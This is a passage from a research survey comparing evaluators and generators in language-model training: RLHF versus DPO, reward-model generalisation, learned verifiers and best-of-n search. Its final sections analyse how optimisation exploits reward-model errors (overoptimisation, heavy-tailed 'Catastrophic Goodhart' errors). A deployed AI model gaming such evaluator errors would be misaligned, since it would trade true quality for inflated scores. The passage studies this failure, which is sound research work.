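Both routes used the same optimiser and settings to train their policies, so only the training pairs differed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it chose the policy's summary.

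The two-stage route did better with the same number of policy training steps. Its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data varied. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already finished DPO, without any new human judgements. This improvement also appeared in the training objective, so it wasn't just a quirk of GPT-4o's judgement.

They considered five explanations before settling on a sixth:

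| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A policy learns more from its own samples | The labels come from a reward model trained on the old data |
| DPO keeps the policy close to the original model less effectively | Both routes used the same form of penalty, and the gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely helped |
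| Reward models make better use of varied data | A reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the data came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't rule out smaller contributions from any of the five. The first objection is also only theoretical. New samples contain no new human judgements, but they could still help a real optimiser make better use of the existing ones.

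### Searching only among policies that suit a simple reward

Their favoured explanation is close to Ng and Russell's argument. If good summaries are easier to recognise than to write, the first stage can learn a fairly simple reward from the preferences. The second stage then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. The assumption of a single goal narrowed the choice of policies in the grid in the same way. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the second stage loses nothing, RLHF finds the policy that best fits the preferences within this smaller set.

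Because the two networks are about the same size, the explanation also requires that training favours simple functions.

DPO also learns a kind of reward, but its scores for individual words are closer to values, which already account for how the rest of the summary could go. Just taking exponentials converts these scores into a policy, so learning DPO's reward is as hard as learning the policy itself.

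Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't need a large network. It is only indirect evidence that judging needs a smaller network than writing, since it doesn't show how large a network has to be to write summaries.

The explanation predicts that the two-stage route should lose its advantage when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

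- **A simpler policy.** They asked for two-word summaries. With a single word there would be nothing to plan, so the reward and the policy would be about equally complex, and two words come close to that. The second stage raised the win rate by only about 1%.
- **A more complex reward.** They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The second stage gave no improvement, although more DPO training gave a slight one.

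Both results fit the explanation but could have other causes. Twenty-five two-word summaries of the same post may be nearly identical, in which case using the reward model to choose among them would make little difference. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model didn't have access to the reference summary, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help.

In the version published at ICLR in 2026, Swamy and colleagues describe the benefit as needing less data. This implies that the gap should close once there are enough preferences to determine the policy everywhere. Instead, the lead held steady at 10 to 12 points, which they attribute to the dataset being far too small.

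### Judging cycles without finding them

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account. It compares two evaluators built from the same language model and trained with the same data and loss. An *explicit reward model* adds a layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. An *implicit reward model* scores the response with DPO's formula, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which uses the probability the model gives to the response. Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models usually rank responses less accurately. One suggested reason was that they have to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them.

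To test this, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is NP-hard. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect cycles, the implicit reward model identified the correct one in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. Yet the language model that produced the implicit scores didn't generate a single correct cycle, even for the training graphs.

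This is possible because the score depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 3, that factor is about 20, so a model that started with a one in a trillion chance of producing a correct answer would end with at most about a 20 in a trillion chance.

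A network could do this at the end of the answer, by lowering the probability of stopping after an incorrect route while leaving the probabilities of all the points in the route unchanged. Its score would then identify the mistake, but the network would be no better at choosing the next point.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the usual accuracy gap between explicit and implicit reward models to the implicit models' greater reliance on specific wording. Suppose a model learns to prefer the one-word response "Yes" to "No", and training changes only its output layer. In an implicit reward model, this adjusts the weights for "Yes" and "No" but does not change the relative scores of "Sure" and "Never". The researchers prove that, in this simplified setting, an implicit reward model ranks pairs of unseen words no better than chance. An explicit reward model can do better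 if the network represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly.

They confirmed this with networks whose layers were all trainable. The models learned to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement to four that disagreed. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so training had pushed the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

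Results on ordinary preference data were less one-sided. The table shows how often each type ranked the better response first, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
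| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A separate scoring layer doesn't always transfer better. The explicit models did much better when the wording changed but the subject didn't. The implicit ones were about 10 points ahead when models trained on chat judged maths and code.

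An earlier study, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), found a more consistent advantage for explicit reward models. It trained explicit and implicit models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on data like the training set and more than 90% on other datasets. Across five types of shift, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower. Most of these datasets contained chat, summaries or answers to questions, so the shifts may have been closer to a change of wording than to the other study's move from chat to maths. This could explain why the two studies' results differ, but neither tested it.

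Lin and colleagues also used each type of reward model to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. A first round on the original preferences had raised the base model's win rate against GPT-4 from 5.88% to 10.09%. Training on labels from the explicit model then raised it to 13.86%, compared with 11.13% for labels from the implicit model.

### Which claims conflict

These findings are compatible, because Swamy and colleagues' main claim is about policies, while Razin and colleagues measured how accurately evaluators rank responses. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. In their experiment with cycles, the model learned from the preferences to judge cycles but not to find them, which is a clear example of such a gap. A second stage probably wouldn't have helped it much, because a reward model can't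 select a correct cycle if the policy never produces one.

The papers conflict over why explicit reward models are more accurate. Swamy and colleagues count this accuracy as support for their explanation because, they argue, an implicit reward model has to learn something more complex. The cycle task shows that a network can learn to verify solutions through its own probabilities without learning to generate them. One artificial task doesn't show that complexity never matters, but it makes implicit models' lower accuracy weak evidence for the complexity explanation.

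Sensitivity to wording could also explain some of the difference between the policies. It fits the ROUGE-L result too, because a score that depends on exact words should be at less of a disadvantage when the objective is to match exact words.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) used a large reward model in place of human judges, so the true probability of each preference was known. Explicit reward models estimated these probabilities more accurately than DPO did and were better at judging newly generated responses. Training a policy on the original pairs, with the explicit model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, worked about as well as repeated rounds of DPO on new samples and took about 42% less training time.

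That result suggests that much of the benefit comes from the evaluator rather than from sampling new responses. This fits the idea that a reward model passes on a simpler version of the preferences, but Zhang and colleagues also give a statistical reason. A label of "75% likely to be better" varies less than a single person's vote, so the policy has less noise to fit. Their method can also use a different language model as the evaluator, which may contribute knowledge of its own.

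The evidence in *Ultra-DPO* (2026) is more mixed. As DPO moved a policy further from the original model, its accuracy on unseen preference pairs kept rising, but its win rate peaked and then fell. A policy can therefore get better at judging responses without getting better at writing them. With RLHF, the reward and the win rate rose together over the range tested. However, when both policies had moved only a short distance, DPO had the higher win rate. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, the better choice between the two methods depends on how expressive the models are, how much data there is and how wrong the assumptions are.

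### Copying solutions or practising against a checker

A related debate compares copying solutions with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks and then changed the rules. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which here means training on example solutions.)

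In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Both methods started from the same partly trained model and used the same amount of computation. Scores are the percentage of games solved in the card game and the percentage of correct steps in the navigation task.

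| Task with changed rules | Starting model | More copying | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Copying made the model worse in every case, while reinforcement learning improved it. In another test, models trained on routes in New York had to navigate other cities under the same rules. Reinforcement learning raised success from 16.7% to 77.8%, and copying reduced it to 11.1%.

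These differences are large, but the researchers supplied the checker instead of training a model to evaluate answers. The results therefore show what a model can gain by practising against a correct objective, not whether the objective would be easier to learn than the solutions. The checker also gave feedback between attempts. With ten attempts per problem, reinforcement learning improved the score on the changed card game by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points with a single attempt. The fall to 1.3% may partly reflect a habit in how the model answered, since a model that kept answering "north" when the rules called for "left" would get almost every step wrong.

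The model still had to learn to copy answers through supervised training before reinforcement learning could work. Without that step, its answers were too disorganised to check. After too much supervised training, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the changed rules.

Later work found that copying can generalise well when a capable model is trained for long enough on detailed reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on maths solutions with long written reasoning, which Chu and colleagues hadn't used. After one pass through the data, the models had improved at maths but not much at other subjects, and some abilities had got worse. After eight passes, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.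 Even training on reasoning from a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%. Weaker models gained less or got worse, and the training made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning more data than copying. In the paper's own setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each maths problem, while the copying model saw one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised a model's average score on twelve tests outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8. Copying did worse with one solution per problem, came close with as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found (about 39,000), and matched it when about 98,000 incorrect attempts were added. Hou and colleagues suggest that the incorrect attempts helped because they contained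 some correct steps.

Copying did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the copied attempts came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. A generator can apparently learn to generalise from a fixed set of solutions as well as by practising, but here the best set came mostly from a search guided by an evaluator.

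## Language models: learned verifiers on problems harder than their training set

Chu and colleagues could write a program to check solutions to their card games. When nobody can write such a program, developers can train a verifier on solutions labelled correct or incorrect. If good solutions are easier to recognise than to find, a verifier trained on easy problems should generalise better to hard ones than a generator trained on the same problems.

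### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, compared a verifier with ordinary fine-tuning. They collected 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and used versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The verifier method had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on written solutions to the training problems.
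2. Draw 100 new solutions to each training problem, and label each one by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train a second network, the verifier, to predict these labels from the problem and the solution.
4. For each test problem, draw 100 solutions and return the one with the highest score.

The labels are easy to produce but imperfect, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. The verifier makes a prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), so it is also a kind of value function, estimating whether an unfinished solution will reach the right answer. It learned more slowly than a verifier that judged only complete solutions, but ended up more accurate.

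The verifier raised accuracy by about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but only when there were enough training problems. With few, it was no better than fine-tuning, probably because it memorised the answers to the training problems before it learned to recognise correct reasoning. This counts against a simple version of the claim that evaluators need fewer examples.

The verifier also chose from 100 attempts at each problem, while the fine-tuned model had only one, so the gain includes the benefit of extra computation. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Like Swamy and colleagues' results with small reward models, this suggests that judging doesn't need a large network. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a small verifier was enough because it often relied on rough cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.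 Such cues might not work on harder problems, and the experiment didn't test this because its test problems were of the same kind as its training problems.

Developers can also use a verifier's score as the reward when training the generator. Dai and Du treat this training and picking among samples as two ways of minimising the same energy. Training the generator does the search in advance, while picking among samples requires a new search for each problem.

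### From easy competition problems to hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of transfer in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. They trained generators and evaluators on levels 1 to 3, then tested them on 500 problems from all levels, about 260 of them from levels 4 and 5. Both kinds of model started from the 7- or 34-billion-parameter version of Llemma, a language model already trained on mathematical text.

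The training solutions came from two datasets. PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, with human judgements of each step. MetaMath contains solutions by ChatGPT, and the researchers used automatic labels for their steps. Some evaluators learned to predict whether a whole solution was correct, some whether each step was correct, and some both.

The researchers mostly used the evaluators for *weighted voting*, in which each sampled solution counts towards its answer in proportion to its score, rather than equally as in a majority vote. The answer with the highest total wins. In one level-5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway, and the task is to find the hallway's length in metres. The wrong answer, 36, got 139 votes, and the right answer, 10, got 99. But the evaluator gave most of the wrong solutions low scores, so the weighted totals were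 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10.

Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by a larger margin on the hard problems. Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than generators do. With re-ranking over 1,024 samples per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on the full test set. Majority voting over 256 samples reached at most 46.4%, even with a generator trained on all difficulty levels.

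### Whether the evaluator lost less than the generator

The conclusion holds only if the generator performs worse when its training leaves out the hard problems, but apparently it did not. The table shows how many of the hard test problems the 7-billion-parameter generator solved in a single attempt.

| Levels in training | PRM800K solutions | MetaMath solutions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9% | 13.7% |
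| 1 to 3 | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| 4 and 5 | 13.0% | 15.3% |

The generators trained only on easy problems did slightly better on hard ones than those trained on both easy and hard problems. The differences are only three to six problems, so they may be due to chance. But because the generators did no worse without hard training problems, there was no drop in performance for the evaluator to reduce.

Weighted voting may also have a larger lead on hard problems because the right answer is more often in the minority there. An evaluator can add little when most samples are right, since a majority vote already gives the right answer. On harder problems it has more room to help, even if it is less accurate. A direct test would have two evaluators, one trained on all levels and one on the easy levels, re-rank the same solutions to hard problems, but the re-ranking experiments used only evaluators trained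 on the easy levels.

A smaller programming experiment comes closer to measuring how much worse the evaluator itself gets on harder problems. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter generator and evaluator on introductory problems, then had the evaluator choose among 16 programs for each test problem.

| Problems | One sample is correct | Evaluator's choice is correct | At least one of 16 is correct |
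|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (100) | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Interview (300) | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition (100) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

A perfect evaluator would have raised the score on introductory problems by 25 points. This one raised it by 11, or 44% of the possible gain, and achieved 42% of the possible gain on the harder interview problems. With 7-billion-parameter models, the shares were 29% on introductory problems and 44% on interview problems. So the evaluator seems to have been about as useful on interview problems as on the kind it was trained on. There were too few competition problems to tell whether this was also true of them, since the larger evaluator's gain there was a single problem.

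Sun and colleagues also used the evaluators as rewards in reinforcement learning. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model that started from PRM800K solutions to easy problems:

| Further training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy problems, rewarded for right answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| All problems, rewarded for right answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
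| All problems, with only the evaluator to score the hard ones | 45.4% | 14.9% |

Training with the evaluator worked better than training with the true answers to the hard problems, perhaps because the evaluator scored each step, while the true answers only showed whether the final result was right. However, training on easy problems without the evaluator did almost as well on the hard ones. The difference was about two problems (14.1% versus 14.9%), and it was also about two with MetaMath. With repeated rounds of DPO, adding hard problems that only the evaluator could score lowered the MetaMath model's accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

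The evaluators trained on step labels also had more information than the generators. The PRM800K generator was trained on steps that people had marked correct, and the evaluator on incorrect steps as well. And because Llemma had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, leaving out levels 4 and 5 restricted only the final stage of training. These experiments are good evidence that an evaluator trained on easy problems remains useful on harder ones, but they don't establish that it transfers better than a generator.

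### Measuring the generation-verification gap

A verifier needs no special training if a language model can simply be asked whether a solution is right. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used this to measure the generation-verification gap for particular models. They drew 128 answers to each question, had a model judge each one, and threw away those with low scores. If J(f) is the average accuracy of generator f, and J(f filtered by g) is the accuracy of the answers that remain after verifier g has judged them, then

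gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Suppose 32 of the 128 answers are correct, and the verifier keeps 40, of which 20 are correct. Accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, so the gap is 25 percentage points. The *relative gap* is this gap divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is 75 points, so it equals one third.

The gap depends on the model's skill as well as the task. A gap of zero could mean that checking is as hard as solving, or that the model is bad at checking. The results for Qwen-2, a family of open models, show both. The trivia questions came from a standard dataset, and the Sudoku puzzles were 4 by 4 grids.

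| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

No model gained even one point on trivia. Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving one, since someone who doesn't know which year a treaty was signed can't tell whether 1648 is right. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest model benefited. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning that even a simple check requires.

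On school mathematics, the smallest models also showed no gap. With some ways of asking for a judgement, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. When models trained on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. By then their answers were less varied, and some models had probably settled on wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong.

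### Models that judge worse than they produce

If the argument from simplicity is right, a model should judge solutions better than it produces them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes the reverse for understanding in general. It suggests that models can generate impressive text and images without a matching ability to understand them, whereas people usually need the understanding first. Its experiments supported the hypothesis, though results varied between tasks and between language and images.

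Researchers have had a similar dispute about planning. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) argues against relying on models to check their own reasoning and plans, while *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) defends self-critique as a way to improve plans.

Later models complicate the question because many check their work without being asked. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check". They found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Asking Qwen3 or DeepSeek models to judge their own finished answers added almost nothing. These models may still be able to verify, because a model that has already fixed the errors it can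 recognise will leave mostly errors that it can't.

Training can also improve self-verification. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to judge their own solutions used significantly fewer tokens to solve a problem and became much more accurate at judging both their own solutions and other models'. The failures of models not trained to verify are therefore weak evidence about what a trained verifier can do.

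Learning to verify may help a model even when it doesn't verify anything at test time. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), small transformers that learned to mark their own steps as right or wrong solved more problems even with checking switched off, so extra computation at test time can't explain the improvement. The paper's explanation is that learning to verify acts as a *regulariser*, an additional constraint in training that makes a network less likely to fit its examples too narrowly.

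### When checking is worth the computation

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks to find out when a verifier helps. They define *verifier gain* as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, and the gain is 22 percentage points. If the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong solutions, the gain falls to 9 points, even though it still accepts 90% of the correct ones.

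Verifiers made this second kind of mistake more often when the solver's solutions resembled their own. Models gained least from judging their own solutions, somewhat more from judging those of other models in the same family, and most from judging those of other families. Training for reasoning strengthened this pattern, making Qwen models better at judging other families' solutions and worse at improving their own answers.

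A verifier from another model family adds a second model's knowledge, so its gain could come from combining the two models, even if checking is no easier than solving. Self-verification adds no such knowledge, and its gains were the smallest, although they leave out some of the benefit of checking because models already check some of their work unprompted while solving. RoboMonkey's results with π₀ showed that a dissimilar verifier isn't always better, but that verifier had learned from a particular policy's outputs, while the models in this study received no special training as verifiers.

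As complexity theory would suggest, gains were larger for Sudoku, 3-SAT and mathematics than for factual questions. They were also small for matrix multiplication. A matrix product can be checked faster than it can be computed, by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results, although Lu and colleagues write that checking offers no shortcut. So a task can have an easy check that a language model doesn't use.

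In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open models, varying the difficulty of the problems and the strength of both the model writing solutions and the model checking them. They measured difficulty by how often the models solved a problem. As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more correct solutions, while their ability to spot wrong ones showed no clear trend.

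The cause complicates the argument from simplicity, because verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39% of their mistaken rejections on the hard problems, their own solution contained an error. Such a verifier is a generator with an added comparison step, much like the regression energy ½ ‖G(x) − y‖², so it has the same difficulty with hard problems as the generator.

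Solutions from stronger generators were also harder to check. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake. A verifier trained on solutions from current models could therefore be less useful for checking later ones, even if the problems stay the same.

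Verifiers helped most when the generator was weak or of medium strength. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, checking by GPT-4o narrowed the gap between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 from 10.3 points to 2.5. On very easy problems, very hard problems, or solutions from strong generators, the gains were at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o did little better than a 7-billion-parameter verifier. Zhou and colleagues also found that, in one case, a weak generator with a strong verifier matched a strong generator alone while using fewer tokens, so checking can save computation. But it helped little on very hard problems, where the argument from simplicity would lead us to expect the largest gains.

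The same question arises when a single model checks its own reasoning. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) cites evidence that once a model has reached a candidate answer, checking rarely changes the result. It argues that a model should use past experience to decide when to check, checking often where mistakes are likely and seldom where it has good reason to be confident.

### Training without a separate verifier

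If an answer key is available, a generator can learn from it without any verifier. In the usual reinforcement learning method for mathematics, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, then receives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. A simple program can compare numbers, but in subjects such as law or biology a correct answer may be worded differently from the key, so developers often use a second language model to decide whether the two match.

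Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a method called VeriFree that removes the second model. It keeps the reasoning z that the model wrote for question x, replaces the model's answer with the reference answer y*, and uses as its reward the probability that the model gives to that answer:

reward = π(y*|x, z)

Suppose the model would give the reference answer 30% of the time after a particular piece of reasoning. The usual method rewards that reasoning with 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree always gives 0.3. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's varies less. VeriFree also trains the model to give the reference answer, more strongly after reasoning that already made that answer likely. The averages are equal only if the answer has exactly one correct wording, though VeriFree also worked in practice when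 there were several.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of college-level knowledge and reasoning, VeriFree did about as well as training with a verifier:

| Model | With a verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 65.9% | 67.2% |

These results show that a separate learned verifier isn't necessary when reference answers exist, at least for answers shorter than seven tokens, like those in this training set. They provide little evidence about verifiers like those of Sun and colleagues, which judge solutions without reference answers, because the verifier that VeriFree replaces only has to compare an answer with the reference. VeriFree also still trains against a score, which it computes from the generator's own probabilities.

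### Exact checkers

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. It doesn't learn those rules from examples, so a difficult theorem can't be out of distribution for it. A longer proof takes more time to check, but the program is no more likely to accept an invalid step. The success of a prover trained against a proof assistant is evidence that searching with a correct objective works, but it doesn't show that a machine can learn such an objective from easy problems and apply it to hard ones.

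The difference matters when models write their own training problems. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) describes three such systems. One of them, STP, sends every proof to a formal verifier, so it can keep raising the difficulty without its labels getting worse. Another, R-Zero, treats the solver's majority vote as the right answer, and this label becomes less reliable as the questions get harder.

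Exact checkers have a different weakness. Many return only a pass or a fail, so if every attempt at a hard problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the generator learns nothing from them. *VeriGate* (2026) supplements a check of the final answer with a learned evaluator that scores individual steps. To test it, the researchers collected 280 school problems and 2,969 competition problems on which every sampled attempt by a small model had failed. Adding the step scores improved training in general, and the gains were particularly large on these hard problems, where the exact check had given no guidance. A model trained on MATH this way also did better on three other sets of maths problems.

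Learned judges can also cover problems whose answers a program can't easily compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with a language model as the judge. Models trained this way on hard-to-check problems, without reference answers, scored 43.4, compared with 39.6 for conventional training on easily checked problems with reference answers. Using the judge on easily checked problems gave 41.2, so more than half of the 3.8-point gain came from the choice of problems.

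## What happens when a search exploits the evaluator's errors

A learned evaluator makes mistakes, and a search for high scores tends to find the outputs that the evaluator wrongly scores highly. An evaluator that is accurate on ordinary examples can therefore still lead the search to a bad output. A proof assistant avoids this problem because it accepts only valid steps, however many proofs a search sends it.

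Suppose an evaluator scores 99.9% of a generator's outputs perfectly but gives the highest possible score to the other 0.1%, which are worthless. A single output has a 0.1% chance of being worthless, but if the evaluator picks the best of 10, the chance rises to about 1%. It is about 10% for the best of 100 and about 63% for the best of 1,000. A test on a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably miss the problem.

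### The best of 100

Small errors on every output also lower the quality of the output a search selects. Suppose true quality and the evaluator's error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. If the search picks the highest-scoring of 100 outputs, that score is about √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55 on average, because the highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of a high score on average. The chosen output therefore has an expected quality of about 1.77, compared with 2.51 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for a random pick.

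Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that when quality and error are normally distributed, quality's share of the score is its variance divided by the sum of the quality and error variances. If quality had a standard deviation of 1 and error had a standard deviation of 2, quality's share would be one fifth, and the best of 100 would have an expected quality of only 1.12.

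The winning score of 3.55 is also about twice the output's true quality. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this kind of bias the optimiser's curse, a name it traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

More search still helps in this example. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates has an expected quality of 2.72. Independent normal errors slow the improvement but never reverse it, so a fall in quality must come from a different kind of error.

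### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can remove the gain from search altogether. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.)

Suppose an output has a score of 20. Its error must be 19 if its quality is 1, or 20 if its quality is 0. The more likely an error of 19 is relative to an error of 20, the more strongly the score supports a quality of 1 over a quality of 0. The table compares a standard normal distribution, a Laplace distribution (which falls off exponentially) and a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

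| Error distribution | Error of 19 compared with 20 | Error of 199 compared with 200 | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 290 million times as likely | 4 × 10⁸⁶ times as likely | Quality keeps rising |
| Laplace | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Quality levels off |
| Student's t | 1.2 times | 1.02 times | Quality returns to the average |

If the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 200 is almost no evidence of quality, because the most likely explanation is one enormous error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that these three outcomes hold when quality has an upper limit and is independent of the error.

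A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't solve this. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy could act like the original model 99% of the time and give responses with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average score would rise by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15, compared with 3.6 for picking the best of 100 responses. If instead one response in 100,000 had an error above a million, the average score would still rise by at least 10, and the divergence would be 0.0003. Average quality would hardly change in either case.

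Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but not that training will find them. Best-of-n is also less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of tails, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a language model. The scores were roughly normal, and a search for unusually high-scoring texts found nothing extreme enough to cause this failure. This suggests the errors are light-tailed too, though the researchers could measure only the scores.

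### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed errors can still make quality fall if they vary more for bad answers than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the highest wrong score catches up after roughly

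n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

samples. For example, let correct scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The evaluator ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, yet n* is only about 23. With enough samples, it will almost always choose a wrong answer. Reducing the standard deviation of the wrong scores to 1.3 raises n* to about 260, so a small change in the spread makes a large difference to how much search is safe.

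Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

### Measuring the rise and fall

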